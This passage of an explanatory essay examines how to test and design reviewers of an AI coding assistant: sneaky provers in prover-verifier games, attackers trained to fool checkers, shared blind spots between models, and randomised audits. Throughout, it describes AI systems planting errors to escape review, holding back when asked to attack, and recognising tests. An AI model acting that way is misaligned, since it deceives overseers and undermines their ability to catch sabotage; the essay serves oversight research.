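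If sneaky solutions have a recognisable style, a verifier can also do well by learning to spot that style instead of the errors. Its catch rate would then not carry over to a saboteur outside the game, who would have no reason to write in the sneaky prover's style. To test for this, the team trained a very small classifier to tell sneaky solutions from helpful ones. It could do so almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than guessing in the last. With one of the alternative rewards, the two styles remained easy to tell apart, and the verifiers did not steadily become harder to fool.

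### What people could check in 45 seconds

The team also tested whether solutions that a small verifier can check are easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. Solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer became harder to judge. The model solved each problem in several ways, and later in training its text became largely unintelligible. The helpful prover's solutions became easier and quicker to judge over the rounds, but it solved only about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

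This study did not include the sneaky prover, so the contractors' errors came from a prover that had been rewarded for being right, though also for being convincing.

The evidence on sneaky solutions comes from an earlier pilot with ten people, who had a minute for each solution. Their accuracy fell from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. Practice would normally make people more accurate, but fatigue could explain the fall.

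Other evidence suggests that the errors did become subtler. GPT-4 rated short passages from the sneaky solutions, and the average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest-rated passage in each solution stayed poor. Early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, but one late solution contained a single arithmetic error, and the rest of its working was consistent with it. The problem asked how much two flatmates would each pay for paint to cover 1,150 square feet, if a gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons instead of three and got $100 each instead of $75.

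If the pilot's result is real, the errors that get past a well-trained verifier are also harder for people to catch. A person checking work the verifier has accepted would then catch a smaller share of its errors than their usual catch rate suggests.

### A catch rate for a stated amount of effort

From the attacks on the verifiers, the manager can learn how well the checker holds up when a model puts a known amount of effort into fooling it, which a test on honest mistakes can't measure. For the verifier a hundredth of the prover's size, that effort was 8,000 training steps with each of three rewards. In the invented example, the catch rate fell from 74% to 14% when the assistant could choose from fifty drafts instead of two. The manager can compare these figures with the effort the assistant could plausibly make unnoticed.

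The reviewer may do worse against an attacker that puts in more effort or spends the same effort differently. Suppose again that one honest mistake in a thousand is of a kind the reviewer never catches. An attacker choosing from fifty drafts has only about a 5% chance of finding one, so the blind spot would barely affect the test result, but an attacker that already knew about it could use it every time.

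An attacker can become more effective by learning from earlier attempts. *Learning Strategies To Break Judges* (Shabadi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) found that errors informed by such attempts were 1.5 times as likely to escape one frontier AI judge, and 3.5 times as likely to escape another, as errors made without that information.

A failed attack is also hard to interpret, because the checker may be robust or the attack may have been too weak to find errors that would have fooled it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) makes this point about attacks on image classifiers. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are far from complete and that there is no simple way to test a verifier against every possible sneaky prover, even within one model family.

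The game may also produce only a narrow range of errors. Zou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Hide and Seek with LLMs*, argue that an attacker trained against a scoring model tends to settle on superficial changes, such as a different constant or conclusion, because these are enough to exploit the scorer's weaknesses. In their own game, the checker must describe the error, and it gets a higher reward if a third model can use the description to correct the solution. This discourages the checker from reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons. But their checker sees the correct answer, which the manager's reviewer wouldn't have.

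A checker that gets better at catching one attacker's errors doesn't necessarily catch a larger share of natural ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, trained a sneaky generator to replace a correct step in a mathematical solution with a wrong one, and a critic to catch it. Both models first trained on examples built from steps that people had labelled, but training them against each other needed no further human labels. A new step counted as wrong if a model solved the problem at least 75% of the time when continuing from the original step but never when continuing from the new one. One generator fooled the original critic 32.5% of the time and a retrained critic 13.2% of the time.

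The team also tested the critics on ordinary AI-written solutions whose steps people had labelled. After two rounds of training, accuracy had risen from 70.8% to 77.7% on one collection, ProcessBench. Accuracy also rose on another, DeltaBench, but only because the share of correct steps that the critic wrongly flagged fell from 54.1% to 31.8%. The share of wrong steps it caught also fell, from 64.0% to 52.8%.

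The generator also has to keep up with the critic. When Chen and colleagues trained the improved critic further against a generator that now rarely fooled it, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. They got better results by having that generator attack the older critic and training on those errors instead.

### Separating the solution from the explanation

The legibility tax gives companies a reason not to use these games, since few would accept an assistant that solves fewer problems. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) try to avoid the tax by splitting the prover's job between two models. They first train a solver for correctness alone and then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work into a form the verifier can check.

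In its faithful role, the translator has to keep the solver's answer and explain it convincingly. In its sneaky role, it has to argue for an incorrect answer, and it is given the correct one so that it doesn't have to solve the problem to avoid being right by accident. The verifier moves first, as in the original game. Kim and Lee prove that the equilibria are exactly the outcomes in which the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound.

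Kim and Lee tested this on similar school problems with small, old models, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for the solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 for the verifier. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right. Accuracy was 56.9% with the faithful translator's explanations and 22.3% with a prover trained in their version of the ordinary game. They note that this comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

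The evidence that the verifier became harder to fool is thin. The sneaky translator needed more training steps in the second round than in the first, but there were only two rounds. Nobody tested whether people found the translated solutions easier to check, although the samples generally became shorter and more structured.

Splitting the work between a solver and a translator also changes which errors the verifier sees. When the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems, a faithful translator has to present the wrong answer. The verifier therefore trains on both errors meant to deceive and honest mistakes that a second model has written up clearly. This is useful for a company whose assistant explains its own changes, because a clear explanation can make a mistake harder to notice.

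### Rewarding a model for its overseer's errors

An attacker can also be useful when nobody is training the checker. In 2025, researchers used an attacker to compare oversight methods in a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A language model saw six good words and four bad ones and gave a one-word clue. A fixed program then guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue, stopping at the first bad one. The true score was the number of good words it guessed before that.

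An overseer, also a program, estimated this score and rewarded the model accordingly. The researchers deliberately gave the overseer flaws. A "negligent" overseer, for example, ignored two of the four bad words, so it overrated clues close to those two.

In some runs, the researchers added an adversarial incentive, which increased the model's reward when the flawed overseer judged its clues more favourably than a flawless reference overseer did. When the two agreed, the reward didn't change. This rewarded the model for finding the flawed overseer's errors, but the model still had to produce clues that the overseer rated highly.

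The researchers compared three methods. In the basic one, the overseer estimated the score unaided. In another, the model had to list the words its clue was aimed at, and the overseer judged whether the program would guess them all. The last method added a critic, a second model that tried to name a bad word that the program would guess before one of those targets. The table gives the true scores with the negligent overseer. The last column gives the scores when the trained model was replaced by a simple search, which sampled random clues and kept the one with the highest reward.

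| Method | Trained model, no added incentive | Trained model, adversarial incentive | Search, adversarial incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 2.78 | 1.73 | 1.12 |
| Model lists its targets | 2.70 | 2.35 | 1.09 |
| Targets and a critic | 2.95 | 2.87 | 3.07 |

With the overseer alone, the incentive cut the true score by more than a third. The overseer's estimate fell only from 4.22 to 4.00, so anyone relying on it would have seen little sign of a problem.

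In the search, the true score fell as low with the list of targets as without it, so listing the targets does not fix most of the problem. It had appeared to with the trained model, which failed to exploit a flaw that the researchers knew was there. They suggest that the search may have done better than the trained model by fitting noise in the program's similarity scores, and they report that their training runs had not fully converged.

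The critic fixed the flaw because it could point to the bad words the overseer ignored. This result was built into the game, where each method covered a given flaw either completely or not at all. None covered the flaw of a "biased" overseer, which underrated the similarity of two bad words even when it considered them. With that overseer and a critic, the search lowered the true score to 1.16.

The manager can use this idea to test the sneaky assistant by giving a copy of the reviewer a known blind spot. If the assistant doesn't find the blind spot, its failures to fool the real reviewer are only weak evidence that the reviewer is reliable. Finding it would show that the assistant can exploit at least that kind of weakness.

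### How well an instructed attacker stands in for a real one

All these attackers make errors because they were instructed or rewarded to. A model with its own aims might behave differently. It could learn about the reviewer over months of ordinary work, or find errors that the attacker never tried in training. It might also hold back when the company asks it to play the attacker, so that the company overrates the reviewer. Rewarding successful attacks makes holding back harder, but reinforcement learning can reward only the attacks that the model tries.

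Some differences would make the instructed attacker harder to catch than a saboteur. The sneaky prover can use any error that changes the answer, but a saboteur needs one that serves its purpose. That can be an error the reviewer usually catches, as in the attack on the shop's website. The instructed attacker's catch rate is therefore a poor predictor of how often the reviewer would catch a particular saboteur.

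The catch rate for an instructed assistant's errors is still an upper bound on the worst-case catch rate, which is the rate for the errors the reviewer is least likely to catch. No mix of errors can have a lower overall rate than that, whatever the attacker's motive. If the reviewer catches 43% of an instructed assistant's errors, the worst-case rate is at most 43%, apart from sampling error. The 82.5% rate for honest mistakes is also an upper bound, but a much looser one. The catch rate for bugs that people plant by hand is another, and a trained attacker can tighten it by trying far more errors.

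This makes bad results more informative than good ones. If an instructed attacker often gets past the reviewer, the reviewer has a weakness that an assistant with the same abilities could use. If the attacker keeps failing, the reviewer's worst-case catch rate may still be far below the measured one. The bound also applies only to the reviewer that the attacker faced. Once the manager retrains the reviewer on the attacker's errors, its score on those errors may overstate how well it catches others, so the next measurement needs a new attacker.

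A failed attack is most reassuring when the attacker closely matches the system that the company worries about. The manager could train a copy of the deployed assistant as the attacker, using the same kinds of changes, and give it at least as much information about the reviewer as the assistant has. Kirchner and colleagues limit their definition of soundness in a similar way. Their verifier only has to reject wrong solutions from models in the same family as the helpful prover, because it will check those models' work.

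Unlike school mathematics problems, real code has no answer key. The manager can partly make up for this by giving the attacker a goal that is easy to check afterwards, such as deleting a particular file on a server it isn't supposed to reach. If the hard part of real sabotage is getting access to the server unnoticed, an attacker that can't delete the file probably couldn't do worse damage there either. This works less well for harm that doesn't require such access, such as subtly bad advice.

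Testing a checker against attacks gives only an upper bound on its worst-case catch rate, no matter how many attacks fail. A lower bound requires an argument that covers every error the assistant could make. Research on guarantees that don't need a trained adversary aims to provide such an argument.

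## When honest mistakes fall in the overseer's blind spots

Many of a well-meaning assistant's mistakes may fall in the reviewer's blind spots even though the assistant didn't choose them to escape review, which would make the contrast between honest and adversarial errors less sharp. An assistant and a reviewer with similar training may misunderstand the same things. An assistant may also make mistakes so unlike a person's that human reviewers don't think to look for them. And reviewers who know that the assistant is usually right may convince themselves that its wrong answers are correct.

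### Two checkers that each miss a fifth

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of errors escape both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 20% escape both and the second checker adds nothing. In general,

```
share missed by both = 0.04 + 0.16 × r
```

where r is the correlation between the two checkers' misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives 12%. (The share can also fall below 4%, if each checker is strong where the other is weak.) Nobody can tell which case applies from the two catch rates, which are 80% throughout.

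An honest, competent assistant checks its work and fixes the mistakes it notices, so the reviewer sees only the ones it missed. Suppose the assistant misses 20 of every 100 errors, and the reviewer would also have missed 20 of the original 100. If their misses are independent, the reviewer misses 4 of the 20 remaining errors and still catches 80%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the reviewer misses 12 of the 20 and catches 40%. If both miss the same 20 errors, the reviewer catches none, even though every error was an honest mistake.

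The manager may not notice the problem, because shared blind spots also distort the measured catch rate. Suppose the reviewer catches 80 of 100 errors, and the manager has a second model search for errors the reviewer missed. If the second model's misses are independent of the reviewer's, it finds 16 of the other 20, so the manager knows of 96 errors and calculates a catch rate of 83%. If it has the same blind spots as the reviewer, it finds none of the 20, and the manager calculates a catch rate of 100%.

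### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and uses the majority output. Some engineers also proposed testing programs by running two versions and assuming the output was right whenever the two agreed. Both ideas depend on the versions rarely failing together.

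*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each student received 15 worked examples for debugging, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

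Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those tests eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect two or more to fail together on only about 126 tests.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. In one of the unshared faults, a programmer forgot to set a function's result. The shared faults tended to be more obscure. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification for either mistake. The shared faults didn't come from one university's teaching either,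 since every shared fault in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

One explanation they offer is that compilers and tests remove the slips and leave the misconceptions. The students' debugging removed the errors they could see, so the remaining errors were disproportionately ones that other students couldn't see either. The example with the self-checking assistant works the same way.

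In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. The agents produced 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million further tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The main cause was a geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs measured the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

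Switching to a different agent often didn't change which tests failed. In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs had at least one failure, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same tests. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131 by removing unusual failures, though the common ones remained. But much of the 387 comes from a single program that failed 10,469 times, which two better programs can outvote. The worst trio failed 419 times.

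*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Campos, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with twelve models and 224 programming problems. The programs did not fail independently, though mixing different models helped somewhat.

### How alike language models' mistakes are

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree even if they have nothing else in common, because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of similarity called CAPA that corrects for this:

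```
CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and would pick the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 1.3%, for a total of 65.3%. Now suppose both are wrong on 12% of questions, as with the correlation of 0.5 above, and always pick the same wrong option on those questions. Both are right on 72%, so they agree on 84%, and CAPA is (0.84 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.54. A CAPA of 0 would mean they agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 would mean they always agree. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its top choice.

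Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between a model's score and its similarity to the judge, measured by CAPA. Part of this is deserved, since more accurate models also tend to resemble the judges more. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

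A judge can raise a model's score either by passing more wrong answers or by rejecting fewer right ones, so these scores are not miss rates. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the two separately on nine sets of problems. Models that were better at solving problems passed a larger share of the wrong answers written by themselves or their own model family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

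Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models gain little from judging their own answers because they have already checked them. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for two older families. If this is right, most of the remaining errors are ones the model can't detect, so asking it to check again won't help much.

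A reviewer from another company may be a better choice, but perhaps less so as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models were more likely to share wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend across 130 models, comparing each only with models from other developers.

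Kim and colleagues also looked at a judge that marks answers by comparing them with its own. Such a judge passes a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself. It also rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong, so it underrates stronger models. A company that uses an older model to review a newer one could therefore miss some errors and wrongly flag some correct answers because of the same gaps in the older model's knowledge.

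Some of the agreement may come from the questions rather than the models. If one wrong option is much more tempting than the others, unrelated models will tend to choose it. That makes little difference to the catch rate, since a reviewer that chooses the same option misses the error whatever the reason. A wrong answer key could distort the results, though, because models that agree on the right answer would appear to share a mistake.

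Newer measurements on other tasks gave similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters, but takes it from earlier research, so the comparison is loose.

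Most of this evidence comes from questions with a fixed set of answers. How far it applies to code review or research is less certain, although the repeat of the missile experiment suggests that shared mistakes also occur in code. Bowkis and colleagues worry about shared mistakes in safety research. They imagine ten papers by AI agents, each giving some evidence that the next model has no hidden aim. Someone who treats the papers as independent will conclude that the risk is low. But if all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption about how models behave, together they may provide little more evidence than one paper would.

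### Mistakes that reviewers do not look for

The manager could avoid a reviewer that thinks like the assistant by having people check the code. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI systems work differently from human minds, so they may make mistakes that no person would make and that human reviewers therefore don't look for. Such mistakes can escape review even if the assistant was never trained against the reviewers.

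For example, an AI agent might write a test of whether another model is scheming and save it in a file called `scheming_test.py`. The model under test could see the name, realize it is being tested, and behave well. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a reviewer might never think to check it, even though renaming the file would take seconds. Bowkis and colleagues add that models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from slight clues, so a model could also recognize a test from details that no reviewer would examine.

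This is an illustration, and the paper doesn't measure how often people miss such mistakes. The indirect evidence is mixed. In the repeat of the missile experiment, the agents' most common fault was an ordinary geometry mistake, and geometry also caused many of the faults the students shared in the 1980s. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research in which image-recognition models trained on more data made more human-like mistakes. OpenAI's code reviewer, however, did worse on Codex's code than on human code, but the reviewer and Codex share an underlying model, so shared blind spots would explain that result just as well.

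Unfamiliar mistakes might even be easier to catch, because they can look odd. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers equally serious mistakes made by people and by AI systems, concealing who made them, and comparing how often reviewers catch each kind. Reviewers can also learn from what they find. After finding one revealing file name, they can check every file name, although the next model may make different mistakes.

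### Overseers who expect the answer to be right

A reviewer's expectations can also create a blind spot. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the sandwiching experiment and think people did well on its exam questions partly because they knew things the model didn't and deferred to it on the rest.

Participants who got an exam question right had sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. Those who sent none did best. That fits the explanation, though people may also have sent more messages about harder questions. The pattern didn't appear on questions about long stories. Nobody could have known those answers in advance, so the improvement there needs a different explanation.

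If people catch a model's mistakes mainly where they know more than it does, their catch rate will fall as models learn more. The mistakes that remain will tend to be on subjects the people know little about, even if the model is doing its best.

In the team's first experiment, the 192 participants each answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model alone got 75% right. People who chatted with it before answering got 69%, and those who first read its arguments for both options got 73%. In 72 cases, someone chose the right answer although the model's own answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read these conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people had caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both.

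The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of the freelancers also received research suggestions from GPT-4. That half got 73% of the questions right, and the other half got 74%.

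Always accepting the model's answer would have scored 75%. People may have caught some mistakes, but if so, they also rejected about as many right answers. For instance, if they had rejected 20% of the wrong answers, a score of 74% would imply that they also rejected 8% of the right ones. Because right answers were three times as common, the two groups would have been about the same size.

Participants' research tended to make them more confident even in wrong answers, often because they took finding no contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant who had settled on a wrong answer wrote: "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

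Lack of expertise may explain part of it. On the questions the model got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research suggestions would help a layperson find the right answer. All participants saw the model's answer before starting their research, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without it. They moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they could tell the difference to some extent.

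In another experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI system had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Those who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked automation. The choice of reviewer can therefore change how many errors are caught, even if the errors stay the same.

A better procedure may also reduce the bias. Rahman (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change 4–10% more accurately after a debate between two AI models than after advice from one. Even people who began with mistaken views improved. Recchia and colleagues didn't test debates with several rounds and say their results are weak evidence about such methods. But they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any such method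 than when they just saw the answer a leading model had chosen for itself.

### A smaller gap and weaker evidence of intent

In the earlier example with four kinds of error, the reviewer caught 82.5% of honest mistakes and 10% of the errors of a fully informed adversary. Suppose the assistant now checks each draft once before submitting it and has the same strengths and weaknesses as the reviewer. The reviewer then sees only the honest mistakes that the assistant missed, and catches 58.6% of them. The gap between the two rates shrinks from 72.5 percentage points to 48.6. This shouldn't reassure the manager, because the gap shrank only through the reviewer catching a smaller share of honest mistakes, and it still catches just 10% of the adversary's errors.

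Honest mistakes are usually easier to catch than planted errors, but some can be harder. A saboteur can only plant an error that it knows is an error. If the assistant and the reviewer share a false belief about how a payment system works, the assistant will act on it in good faith and the reviewer will approve the result every time. A saboteur with the same belief would not think to exploit it, and would have to rely on blind spots it knows about, such as the reviewer's failure to open other files.

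The manager should also be slow to suspect sabotage just because an error got past the reviewer. Suppose one error in 1,000 is deliberate and the reviewer misses 90% of deliberate errors. If the reviewer misses 17.5% of honest mistakes, the chance that a missed error was deliberate is about 0.5%. If it misses 60% of honest mistakes, as in the two-checker example with a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 0.15%.

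The reviewer misses 90% of cross-file errors, whether they are honest or deliberate, so once the manager knows that the error is a cross-file one, the reviewer's miss is no further evidence of sabotage. The kind of error is some evidence, because a saboteur would make more errors of that kind. If cross-file errors are 5% of honest mistakes and all of a saboteur's, the chance that this one was deliberate rises to about 2%. But if the assistant checks its own work first, cross-file errors make up 26% of the honest mistakes that reach the reviewer, and the chance is only about 0.4%.

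Evidence of what the assistant knew would be more useful. In the refund function, the assistant relied on a helper that returned the list price instead of the price the customer had paid. If the log shows that the assistant never opened the helper's file, the helper's name probably misled it. If the assistant had read the file and described the problem in its notes but used the helper anyway, it would be much harder to believe that the mistake was honest.

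## Checks that hold wherever the errors are placed

An error seldom shows whether its author meant it, so the manager would do better with a check that works equally well on honest and deliberate errors. Engineers who send data over unreliable lines have long had two kinds of check, only one of which works against an adversary.

### Checksums and keyed codes

A checksum is a short number that the sender calculates from a message and sends along with it. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the two numbers differ. A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a message scrambled at random by noise on the line has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of still matching its checksum.

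The same checksum may catch nothing when a person alters the message deliberately. The method of calculation is public, so someone who changes "pay 10" to "pay 1,000" can work out the new checksum and send that too. Encryption doesn't always help. With CRC-32, a common 32-bit checksum, flipping particular bits of a message flips the same bits of the checksum whatever else the message contains. Early Wi-Fi networks encrypted the message and its CRC-32 by flipping bits in a secret pattern. In 2001 researchers showed that an attacker could alter such a message and correct its checksum without reading either.

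A message authentication code prevents this with a key that only the sender and receiver know. The code depends on both the message and the key, and a forger without the key can do little better than guess. A 32-bit code therefore misses any given alteration about one time in 4.3 billion, even if the forger chose the alteration carefully. Real systems usually use longer codes, since a patient forger can make billions of guesses. The bank in Anderson and Needham's example could have stopped its card fraud with a code calculated from both the PIN and the account number.

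The odds are the same for the checksum and the keyed code, but the randomness comes from different sources. The checksum relies on random noise, which an adversary can replace with a deliberate change, while the keyed code relies on a random choice of key, which the adversary neither knows nor controls. Most checks that work against an adversary rely on the checker making a random choice that the adversary doesn't know when acting.

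A keyed code guarantees only that the message arrived as the sender wrote it, provided the key stays secret and nobody finds a shortcut for calculating codes without it. It would not catch the faulty refund function, because the assistant is the legitimate sender. To catch errors in the work itself, the manager needs a different secret, such as which parts the reviewer will examine.

### Inspections the other side can't predict

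*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studies an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. The inspector must allow for an opponent who may have tampered with the whole collection to make a violation harder to detect. Game theorists call such problems inspection games. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys their use in arms control, auditing and environmental monitoring.

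Suppose the reviewer has time to check only one of two places in each change, and 90% of honest errors are in the first. If the place it checks contains an error, the reviewer always finds it. The table compares three policies, assuming the adversary knows the policy but not which place the reviewer will check in a particular change.

| Chance of checking the first place | Honest errors caught | Adversarially placed errors caught |
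|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 0% |
| 75% | 70% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

With an even split, the adversary gains nothing from knowing the policy, because both places are equally risky. But the manager then catches 40 percentage points fewer honest errors.

Whether an even split is worth the extra missed honest errors depends on how common and how harmful deliberate errors are. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 honest errors a year, each costing the company one unit, and one deliberate error. A reviewer that always checks the first place misses 100 honest errors and the deliberate one. With an even split, it misses 500 honest errors on average and has a 50% chance of missing the deliberate one. The split therefore adds 400 units in losses from honest errors and saves, on average, half the cost of the deliberate error. It is better only if the deliberate error would cost more than 800 units,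 which a stolen customer database might but a misplaced refund would not.

An even split is best against the adversary only if an error does the same damage in both places. If a deliberate error does three times as much damage in one place as in the other, the reviewer should check the more damaging place 75% of the time. The expected damage is then the same wherever the adversary puts the error, and is half the maximum expected damage under an even split.

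The best odds also change if the adversary can see inspections as they happen. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a game, based on one of Dresher's, in which the inspector has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period. In the simplest case, the inspector has one visit in two weeks. The adversary gains 1 from an undetected violation, loses 1 if the inspector catches it, and otherwise gets 0.

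If the inspector flips a fair coin to choose the week, the other side should wait. Half the time the visit comes in week one, and the other side can safely violate in week two. Otherwise the inspector is certain to come in week two, so the other side behaves. Waiting gains 1/2 on average. If the inspector instead comes in week one with probability 1/3, waiting gains only 1/3. Violating at once also gains 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so neither plan does better.

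When an inspector has one visit to use in n periods and the penalty is b, von Stengel's formula puts the probability of visiting in the first period at 1/(n + b). If the penalty in the two-week case rises from 1 to 8, that probability falls from 1/3 to 1/10, and so does the other side's average gain. A heavier penalty lets the inspector save the visit for later, and it deters violations until it is used. But this works only on someone who minds the penalty, and von Stengel also assumes that a visit always exposes a violation in progress.

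The inspector can safely publish these probabilities. In a version of the game where the inspector commits to them in advance, the other side acts legally as long as any visits remain. The verifier in a prover-verifier game gains a similar advantage by committing first. But the outcome of each random draw must stay secret until the other side has acted. If the reviewer picked its files with a random number that the assistant could read in a settings file, the assistant would know where it could safely put an error.

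### Random expert audits

The manager could also have an expert examine a random 5% of the assistant's changes in depth. If the expert catches 98% of the errors in those changes, the audit catches any single error with probability 0.05 × 0.98, or 4.9%. If the assistant repeats the error in 50 changes, the chance of catching it at least once is

```
1 − (1 − 0.049)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92
```

Audits like this are therefore good at exposing repeated errors. An error selected by training, such as the hidden payment failures, would appear in many changes, and the company could search for the rest after finding one instance. A saboteur who needs many small errors to do real damage would be just as likely to be caught.

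A saboteur who needs only one error escapes 95.1% of the time. To catch a single error with 90% probability, the expert would have to examine about 92% of all changes. If the assistant cares about penalties, the company could try to deter it instead, but the penalty would have to be more than 19 times what the assistant stands to gain. An audit after the change goes live may also find the error too late to prevent the damage.

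It makes more sense for the expert to examine every change that could do great damage, such as any change to the payment system, and a random sample of the others. This assumes the manager can recognise the dangerous changes before anyone has examined them closely. A change to a date function that the payment system uses might not look dangerous.

Random audits also help with unnoticed errors, which distort the manager's other records. Suppose the reviewer accepts 10,000 changes, and the expert audits 500 of them at random and finds errors in 10. After allowing for the 2% of errors the expert misses, the manager can estimate that about 204 of the accepted changes are wrong. This estimate is valid wherever the assistant put its errors, because the assistant couldn't know which changes the expert would draw. If the expert finds no errors, there could still be up to about 60, according to the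 rule medical statisticians use for unseen side effects. A clean audit is therefore good evidence against a widespread problem, but it does almost nothing to rule out a single act of sabotage.

All of this depends on the 98% figure. If it is an average over honest mistakes, the expert may have blind spots too, and an adversary who knows them can repeat the same error 50 times without being caught. Random selection keeps the adversary from exploiting the choice of which changes to examine, but the expert must still be able to catch every kind of error.

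### How financial auditors look for fraud

Financial auditors have to look for both honest mistakes and fraud. ISA 240, the IAASB's standard on fraud, distinguishes them by whether the action behind a misstatement was intentional. Fraud is harder to detect, partly because people plan it to go unnoticed. They may forge documents, leave transactions out of the books or lie to the auditor. If several people collude, the auditor may find false evidence persuasive.

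The revised standard, which applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, requires auditors to make some of their procedures unpredictable. They might test accounts that seem too small to matter, change the usual timing, or visit a site unannounced. This is because, as in an inspection game, people who know the auditor's normal procedures may be better able to conceal fraud.

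Other requirements cover the places where fraud is most tempting. Auditors must start by presuming that a company's revenue figures carry a risk of fraud. They must also test accounting entries made at the end of the reporting period, even if they think managers are unlikely to have overridden the company's controls. If they find fraud, they must reconsider whether managers' earlier statements and the evidence they had already accepted are reliable, because fraud in one account gives much more reason to doubt the others than an honest mistake does.

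Even so, fraud comes to light more often through tips than through auditors. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by an association of fraud examiners, covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* identifies that method as internal audit, which puts its share at roughly 15%. Internal auditors work for the organisation itself, whereas ISA 240 applies to the outside auditors who examine its accounts.

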